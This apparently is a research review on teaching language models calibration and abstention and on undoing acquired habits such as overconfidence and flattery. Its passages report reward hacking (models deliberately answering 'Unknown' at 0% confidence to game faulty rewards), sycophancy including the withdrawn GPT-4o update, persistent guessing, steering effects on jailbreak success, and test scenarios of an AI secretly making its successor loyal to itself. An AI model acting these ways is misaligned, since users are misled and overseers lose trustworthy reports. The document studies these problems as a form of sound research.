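Simply asking the model to say "I don't know" made it withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. Given the same instruction, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered only 0.2% of the questions. The longer prompt balanced answering and abstaining better, but only about 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers under it were right, below the 70% at which answering becomes better than abstaining.

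Kalai and colleagues found a similar result with four leading models of late 2025. The models abstained more when the prompt stated a higher threshold, but they were too confident to abstain enough, and all four ended with negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. A prompt can make use of whatever confidence estimate a model has, but improving that estimate takes training, which needs a way to score the estimate.

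### Scoring a stated confidence

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, measures how far a stated confidence is from the outcome. Let $q$ be the confidence, and let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is

$$(q - a)^2$$

Suppose a model's answers to a certain kind of question are right 70% of the time. It could state various confidence levels, with these results:

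| Stated confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The expected loss is lowest at 70%, the true figure. This holds for any true probability $p$, because

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, and the second doesn't depend on $q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

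The Brier score also measures how well a model's confidence separates answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely, which expected calibration error does not. In the worked example from the start of the report, the model could bring its calibration error to zero either by stating 71% for every answer or by stating each group's true accuracy, 75% or 65%. Its average Brier score would fall from 0.218 to 0.206 in the first case and to 0.204 in the second, because only the second separates the two groups.

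### Learning from labeled examples

The simplest way to teach a model about its own limits is to show it examples. The difficulty is that the right label depends on the model, since a question that one model can answer may be beyond another. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, therefore built the examples from each model's own attempts:

1. The model answers every training question once.
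2. A program compares the answers with the correct ones.
3. If the model was right, the training example consists of the question, the correct answer and "I am sure". If it was wrong, the example ends with "I am unsure" instead.
4. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples follows.

These labels provide the contrast that a list of wrong answers lacks. But the examples also contain the correct answers to questions the model got wrong, so they teach more than uncertainty.

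The researchers tested the result by ranking a model's answers by confidence and calculating average precision, which is high when the right answers come first. They compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers. ParaRel is a set of factual questions, and MMLU covers academic subjects.

| Test | 7B model, ordinary | 7B model, R-Tuning | 13B model, ordinary | 13B model, R-Tuning |
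|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, subjects used in training | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 78.1 | 74.6 | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| MMLU, subjects used in training | 58.2 | 59.1 | 51.9 | 68.9 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 66.4 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

The larger model (13 billion parameters) gained a lot, including on subjects absent from its training. The smaller one gained little and did worse on new ParaRel subjects. The measure also rises when a model gets more answers right, so some of the improvement may not come from better judgment of its own answers.

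A single attempt is a crude test of whether a model can answer a question, because the model may guess correctly. In a variant of the method, the model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers get the "unsure" label. This variant generally gave higher scores.

In another early study, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argued that prompting alone cannot produce good calibration. They found that a thousand graded answers were enough to train an uncertainty estimate that beat existing methods. Good results required training that adjusted the model's internal features instead of only reading them. The estimates also worked on answers from other models, which suggests that they partly measured how hard a question is for any model. This is not quite self-knowledge, but it may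 be good enough in practice.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Reinforcement learning normally rewards only right answers, so it encourages guessing for the same reason that tests do. One might replace that reward with the Brier score, but then a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two:

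$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the model states its true probability of being right, so that $q = p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This average reward rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating honestly how likely that is. An answer with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.01 on average, more than the zero the model would earn by being wrong on purpose.

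The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they left out one or both of the needed paragraphs, so many were hard or impossible to answer from the text. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. The researchers tested it on the same kind of question and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

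| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration term almost eliminated the error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It also made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which lowering confidence equally on every answer would not have done. After training on correctness alone, the AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. With the calibration term, it rose to 0.69.

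Damani and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the correctness-only model for such an analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the calibration-trained model raised its error to just 0.09. Most of what the model learned about confidence therefore came from the reward.

This method teaches calibration but not abstention. If asked for an unknown birthday, a perfectly trained model would still name a date, with a confidence of about 0.3%. To make it abstain, a developer would have to add a rule, such as replacing every answer below 75% confidence with "I don't know".

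#### Rewards that go wrong

Small changes to the reward can ruin it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward is $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$. For honesty to be the best policy, this has to peak at $c = p$, so its slope there must be zero:

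$$p f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0$$

As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer must also never fall, and the reward for a wrong answer must never rise. A right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one even when confidence is close to zero. Otherwise, an unsure model can gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

Doubling the Brier term in Damani and colleagues' reward breaks the last condition. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. The model can then earn more by deliberately answering wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic score creates the same problem when $p$ is below about 65%.

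Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each reward. The table shows its accuracy on questions like those Damani and colleagues used, sorted by difficulty, and on the easiest group in a collection of math problems.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mathematics, easiest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
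| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The faulty rewards did the most damage, in relative terms, on hard questions, where the model could gain the most reward by giving up. It answered some questions with just "Unknown" and 0% confidence. A developer who wanted the model to abstain when its chance of being right was below 50% might welcome such replies. But the model also gave up on mathematics problems that it could otherwise have solved more than half the time, so it was not following that threshold accurately.

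A reward can meet all the conditions and still train a model poorly. One such reward, which punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence, lowered accuracy on the easiest mathematics problems to 33.1%. Tan and colleagues found that rewards of this type tend to make a model less overconfident, while rewards closer to plain correctness leave it more overconfident. The Brier term punishes overconfidence and underconfidence equally.

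#### The link to the threshold rule

Tan and colleagues also show that rewards of this kind are averages of the threshold rule over many thresholds. A model that states confidence $c$ is in effect agreeing to answer whenever the threshold $t$ is below $c$ and to abstain whenever it is above. If $w(t)$ is the weight on each threshold, the rewards for right and wrong answers are

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

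Setting $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives $f(c) = 1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used. A model that learned to maximize this reward perfectly would also abstain correctly at any threshold, so calibration and abstention do not need separate training.

### Rewarding abstention directly

A developer can also give "I don't know" its own reward, without using percentages. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $r$ for abstaining. If $p$ is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when $2p - 1 > r$, so the threshold for $p$ is $(1+r)/2$. They trained two small models on about 8,000 examples each. The next table shows the results on four-option medical exam questions with "I don't know" added as a fifth option.

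| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Qwen (4B): right / wrong / abstained | Granite (2B): right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

At −0.5 neither model abstained, which makes sense because the threshold equals the 25% chance of guessing right among four options. At 0.3, Qwen answered 10.3% of the questions wrong, compared with 32.5% before training. But its share of right answers fell from 67.5% to 48.0%, so it lost almost one right answer for every wrong one it avoided.

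Granite almost stopped answering. Before training, it was right on just under half of the questions, and a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones should abstain on everything once the threshold exceeds its average accuracy. Granite could still tell them apart to some extent, since about 71% of the few answers it gave at a reward of 0 were right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

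#### When the model never abstains

On open-ended mathematics problems, reinforcement learning failed to teach Granite to abstain at all. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. Unlearning methods face the same obstacle when used to teach refusals.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) train a model by drawing several replies to a question and comparing each reply's reward with the average of the others. They multiply the threshold rule by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0. They explain that if every reply in the group is an answer, all the rewards contain the same $-t$, which cancels in the comparison. Raising the penalty can therefore directly affect what the model learns only when at least one of the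 sampled replies is an abstention.

Fine-tuning a model on some abstentions before reinforcement learning can teach it to abstain, but it may give up more right answers than wrong ones. Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, it got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Reinforcement learning alone had produced 66% right and 34% wrong, although the two runs used different rewards for abstaining. When they chose the answers to replace by R-Tuning's method, the results were even worse, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. They suspect this was because too many of the fine-tuning examples, about 60%, had "I don't know" as the answer.

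#### Changing the model or checking its answers

Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with training a separate selector to decide which of the model's answers to show. They used Qwen3-14B and trained on trivia questions. The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. It sees only the question and the proposed answer, unlike the otherwise similar classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained to read a model's internal components.

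The next table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the researchers did not use when training the model to abstain. The score is the average reward per question under the threshold rule. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions, which the researchers also did not use in training.

| Method | Trivia: answered | Trivia: wrong, among answers | Trivia: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong, among answers | NQ-Open: score |
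|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.14 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.01 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.02 |
| Original model judging its own answers, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.02 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.03 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.04 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.01 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

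The selector did best on trivia, where it let through more answers than the model's own judgment did, and a smaller share of them were wrong. It was also faster to train, taking under two hours for three runs, compared with almost 24 hours for the twelve runs of reinforcement learning.

Terven and colleagues call their reinforcement learning results inconclusive, referring to the differences between the four versions, which varied from run to run. All four scored much better than the original model, mostly by answering far fewer questions. But the best version had learned to be cautious more than to weigh its confidence against a penalty. When the stated threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of trivia questions it answered fell by only about two percentage points.

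On NQ-Open, no method beat always abstaining. This is partly a grading problem, because the grading program accepted only listed wordings of each answer. A person reviewed 150 responses with a chatbot's help and found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right. Correcting these grades brought the selector's score close to zero but not clearly above it.

### How far the lesson carries over

Abstention and calibration are useful as dispositions only if they extend to questions unlike those in training. The evidence so far shows that they partly do. On unfamiliar tests, Damani and colleagues' model was much better calibrated than the one trained on correctness alone, but its calibration error was still seven times as high as on familiar questions. Its confidence levels for different answers to the same unfamiliar question also often added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could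 be right.

Making calibration transfer better can weaken other abilities. Before training one version of their model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 examples of careful reasoning about uncertainty. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, this lowered calibration error on unrelated tests from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect that the fine-tuning, which was meant to teach a disposition, also made the model forget some of the content it had learned.

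Terven and colleagues' selector shows that the ability to rank answers can transfer to a new dataset even when the threshold for accepting them does not. On NQ-Open, it still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648 for the original model's own judgment. But it accepted too many wrong answers because the researchers had used trivia questions to convert its scores into probabilities. In a case like this, a small sample of graded answers from the new subject might be enough to correct the conversion.

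Research on other dispositions suggests that the choice of training material matters. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). This cut the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

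By analogy, a model might learn more about its limits from material that explains when and why to admit uncertainty than from thousands of trivia questions labeled "sure" and "unsure". Kutasov and colleagues did not test this, and such training might not generalize. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. To decide when to abstain, a model also has to estimate whether a particular answer is right, which it cannot do from a principle alone.

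### How often leading models guess

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test how much four leading models of late 2025 still guessed. They asked each model all 4,326 questions without mentioning any penalty for errors. They then added a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and checks whether the answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. The percentages below follow from their published scores with and without an error penalty.

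| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro got the most questions right but almost never abstained, so it gave false answers to nearly all the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions and still got 30% wrong. None of the four models abstained reliably, but their answers often contained the information needed to do so. The safeguard cut errors by a third to two thirds without any training, because a guess tends to change from one attempt to the next, as Kalai's invented birthdays did. It cannot catch an error that the model makes consistently.

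The safeguard also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty of 1 for each error, all four models scored higher with the safeguard.

Models that know more do not necessarily abstain more. According to the website Live in the Future, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions on its AA-Omniscience test correctly, a record at the time. When the model did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. If that rate covers all the questions it did not answer correctly, the model was wrong on almost 40% of the whole test and abstained on only about 5%. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5 and the four in the table, so these figures, which run up to spring 2026, may not hold for the strongest models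 at the end of the year.

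## Bad habits that training itself put in

Training can also make a model's dispositions worse. A pretrained model whose confidence matches its accuracy may become overconfident once a developer trains it on people's preferences, and a model that sometimes declines to answer impossible questions may stop declining after training on mathematics. A developer can sometimes remove these acquired dispositions by undoing the training that caused them, but this requires an earlier version of the model that behaved better, and it also removes some of the improvements the training was meant to produce.

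### Overconfidence after preference training

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The pretrained version's confidence in an option closely matched how often that option was right. After post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a chatbot, the match was much worse.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found the same change in all seven models it compared on MMLU-Pro, a harder test. The table shows three of them.

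| Model | Accuracy, before → after post-training | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 27.9% → 29.8% | 0.02 → 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 49.4% → 47.8% | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 43.6% → 43.1% | 0.06 → 0.45 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the error comes from inflated confidence. Average confidence on a set of difficult science questions rose from around 40% to over 90%.

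Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. They ask a model the same question 50 times, group the answers by meaning, and treat the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Suppose that on a certain type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time, and the model gives A with probability $q$. The average pretraining loss is

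$$-0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log (1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$, so pretraining favors a model whose answers vary as much as the truth does. If training instead rewards right answers, the average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The model then does best by always answering A. It is still wrong 40% of the time, but its answers no longer vary, so by this measure its confidence is 100%.

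Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and the one fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but the one that had also gone through preference training with DPO was much worse. This fits the explanation, since pretraining and fine-tuning use the same loss and DPO uses a different one. Pretrained models, which have no later training to undo, also became badly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering, so post-training is not the only cause of poor calibration.

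Preference training can also affect wording. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model predicts which replies people will like, and its scores guide the training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested one reward model and found an average score of 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers with emphatic expressions of certainty, and −1.86 for answers with expressions of doubt. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to avoid sounding unsure, even when it had reason to be unsure.

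#### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair leaves the weights alone and divides every logit by a number $T$, called the temperature, before converting the logits into probabilities:

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With two options and $T = 2.5$, a confidence of 99% becomes 86%, 90% becomes 71%, and 60% becomes 54%. If post-training had multiplied all the logits by 2.5, this temperature would undo the change exactly.

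Kadavath and colleagues studied a model trained with human feedback that appeared very badly calibrated. Applying the same temperature, 2.5, across several tests largely fixed its calibration on all of them. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no single temperature can correct.

Temperature scaling can achieve little in a bad case. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a model trained through reinforcement learning to answer correctly, which stated confidence levels between 50% and 100% on medical questions. The best temperature was about 48, which squeezed these levels into a range from 50% to about 62%. This brought them closer to the model's accuracy on average but did not change the order of the answers, so a developer who wanted to show users only the most reliable answers would have picked the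 same ones as before. Temperature scaling also does not fix overconfident wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that even at the highest temperature, models produced more emphatic expressions than doubtful ones.

#### Averaging with the earlier weights

Hu and colleagues instead mixed a model's weights from before post-training with its weights from afterward. In the simplest version,

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}} = \theta_{\text{after}} - (1-\lambda)(\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}})$$

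The second form shows that this subtracts a fraction of the change that post-training made. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it takes back a tenth. The method needs no further training. (Their main results use a curved path between the two sets of weights, but a straight line gave similar ones.)

The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. BBH is a set of reasoning tasks, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

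| Measure | BBH ($\lambda = 0.9$) | GPQA ($\lambda = 0.7$) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before post-training | 46.5% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy after post-training | 50.7% | 29.1% |
| Accuracy of the mixture | 51.0% | 33.0% |
| Calibration error after post-training | 0.198 | 0.320 |
| Calibration error of the mixture | 0.074 | 0.065 |

On BBH, undoing about a tenth of the change removed almost two thirds of the calibration error and left accuracy intact. The small gains in accuracy are less reliable, because Hu and colleagues picked a favorable $\lambda$ for each test. However, they report larger gains on MMLU-Pro, of more than four percentage points, for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models.

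As $\lambda$ falls, the mixture loses some of the intended benefits of post-training. It follows instructions less reliably and produces more toxic text, though no mixture was less safe than the pretrained model. Hu and colleagues therefore advise developers to repeat their safety tests on any mixture they intend to use.

This is forgetting in the broad sense, because it removes part of a learned change without supplying examples of good calibration. It fits the exception to the general argument against forgetting, since later training had overridden a good tendency. But it can restore only what the pretrained model had, in this case sensible probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice question.

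New learning can also repair the damage. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model with calibration as an explicit goal. This fine-tuning produced the best calibration of the methods compared in the paper, and DPO produced the worst.

### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A developer can also go all the way back to the earlier weights. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

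OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night, to reduce the harm, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery.

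The reversal removed the new behavior because OpenAI still had the old weights and the problem came from a single update. It also removed any improvements in that update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, called the restored version "more balanced" but still announced further changes to training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery.

#### Whether earlier weights are free of flattery

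Going back further would not necessarily help. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most flattery was usually present before preference training, the stage researchers often blame for it. They tested three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. The table shows OLMo 3, the model in which the later stages added the most flattery.

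| Test | Pretrained | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer when the user objects | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or spares the user in personal advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiable answers.

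This complicates the usual account that flattery comes from people's ratings. Ratings may still be partly responsible, because other chatbots wrote a sizable part of the example answers, and those chatbots had been through preference training. Yang and colleagues also could not test the largest models, whose developers do not release intermediate versions. But for these three models, no earlier version was free of flattery. A developer could undo a bad update, but would need some other method to reduce flattery below its level before the update.

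### Subtracting a trait from a model's activations

Persona vectors, a technique that Anthropic published in 2025, are meant to work on a trait without restoring old weights. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or a tendency to hallucinate. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from nothing more than a written description of the trait. An automated procedure obtains one group of responses that show the trait and another group that don't, and the vector is the difference between their average activations:

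$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Researchers can then add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model generates text, as Ferrando and colleagues did with their features for names. A positive multiple strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Weakening the trait this way is suppression, because the weights stay the same.

Yang and colleagues used a closely related method to find a direction for flattery. They collected 450 prompts in which a user describes themselves, states an opinion and asks the model to choose between answers A and B. They ran each prompt twice, changing only the answer letter, so that one run agreed with the user and the other did not. They then averaged the difference in activations at that letter. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half of the prompts, so the direction could not simply represent a letter.

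They then tried the direction on 20 new prompts from users with plausible but mistaken beliefs. A language model rated the flattery in each reply from 0 to 100.

| Model | Direction subtracted | Unchanged | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

Subtracting the direction lowered the scores and hardly affected the replies' coherence. But with so few prompts, only the reduction for OLMo 3 is clearly larger than chance could produce. In the other two models, adding the direction had a much larger effect than subtracting it.

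Other experiments found bigger reductions. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that a steering vector lowered flattery in all 30 combinations of models and settings tested. In one of them, the rate for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 57.0% to 25.3%. Some flattery always remained, at similar rates regardless of the starting rate, so the reductions were largest where flattery had been most common.

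#### Effects on hallucination and general ability

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested persona vectors for flattery and hallucination on three chat models. The unchanged models scored between 4% and 34% on the two traits. Strongly subtracting the vectors pushed every score below 6%. The replies stayed coherent except when the researchers subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama 3.1, whose coherence score fell to 40%.

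A low hallucination score here means the replies show little sign of made-up content. Tang and colleagues did not check whether the steered models still answered the questions they could answer, so the result does not show that subtraction makes a model better at telling which questions it can answer. Amplifying the components that promote abstention had made models decline more questions, both those they could answer and those they could not, and subtracting a hallucination vector could do the same.

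*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) measured how much general ability models lose when they are steered away from a different kind of hallucination, in which a model ignores a passage in the prompt and answers from memory. Most steering methods made the models use the passage more and caused only small losses on MMLU and math word problems. But when the passage was irrelevant, accuracy dropped significantly with every method. The models had become more likely to use whatever the prompt contained, even when it didn't help.

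"Persona Vectors," by Chen, Arditi and others, also proposes using the vectors during training, which it calls preventative steering. Suppose a developer has to fine-tune a model on data that would teach it to flatter. The developer adds the flattery vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterward. Because the vector already produces the flattery, training doesn't need to change the weights as much in that direction. Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering over subtraction because it preserves MMLU scores.

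Tang and colleagues confirmed that advantage but found that the method left much of the trait in place. They fine-tuned the models on data that showed each trait, which raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest preventative steering, flattery still scored between 28% and 76% and hallucination between 70% and 95%. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs. These figures are not directly comparable with those for subtraction, because the researchers applied subtraction to the ordinary models instead of the fine-tuned ones.

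The hallucination vector also changed how the models handled harmful requests. For the smaller Qwen model, the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while its hallucination score fell only to 77.3%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the model's refusals, so the steering may have prevented that damage. The flattery vector had small and inconsistent effects, and in Llama it raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, but a vector named after one trait evidently affects others, so a developer who subtracts it may remove more than intended.

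### Filtering out bad examples or adding good ones

Few experiments have compared forgetting with new learning for the same disposition. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether a model behaves badly partly because its training text describes AI systems that behave badly.

Their test consists of 4,174 short scenarios, each with one action that fits the intentions of the AI's developers and one "misaligned" action that does not. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers ran every question with the options in both orders, so a preference for one position could not affect the result.

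The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with material about AI filtered out. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. One model's documents described AI systems that behaved badly, and the other's described AI systems that behaved well. The researchers wrote documents for about two thirds of the test questions and none for the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

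| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, which suggests that part of the tendency was a learned habit. Adding documents with good examples helped much more. On questions without matching documents, filtering removed 45% of the misaligned choices and adding documents removed 85%. These questions are the fairer test because the added documents nearly gave away the answers to the others. Doing both worked about as well as adding documents alone.

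#### How fair the comparison is

The filter was crude. It used lists of terms to find text about AI in general and text that described other intelligent non-human beings negatively. It discarded 9.3% of the pretraining text, including descriptions of AI systems that behaved well. A filter that removed only the bad examples might have done better, so the experiment may understate what filtering can achieve.

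The added documents, by contrast, suited the test very well. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents for each matching question, explaining why the AI chose the good action and avoided the bad one. A model that had never read about such choices would lack that reasoning. They suggest that this limited the filtered model, as in the earlier studies of toxic language.

Each question has only two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The unfiltered model's 45% may therefore reflect the lack of a clear preference more than a bad habit. If so, the added documents mainly taught a disposition the model did not have. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well in a long task, which models of this size cannot carry out.

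#### After post-training

All four models then received the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The benefit survived post-training, although the latter model became slightly worse than before. Tice and colleagues attribute this decline to safety examples that mostly covered harmful requests from users rather than misbehavior by the AI.

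The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI now did better than the model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that the extra exposure may have made the bad behavior easier to train away. The advantage did not hold when they added the same kind of documents late in training, so this result is not a reason to add them.

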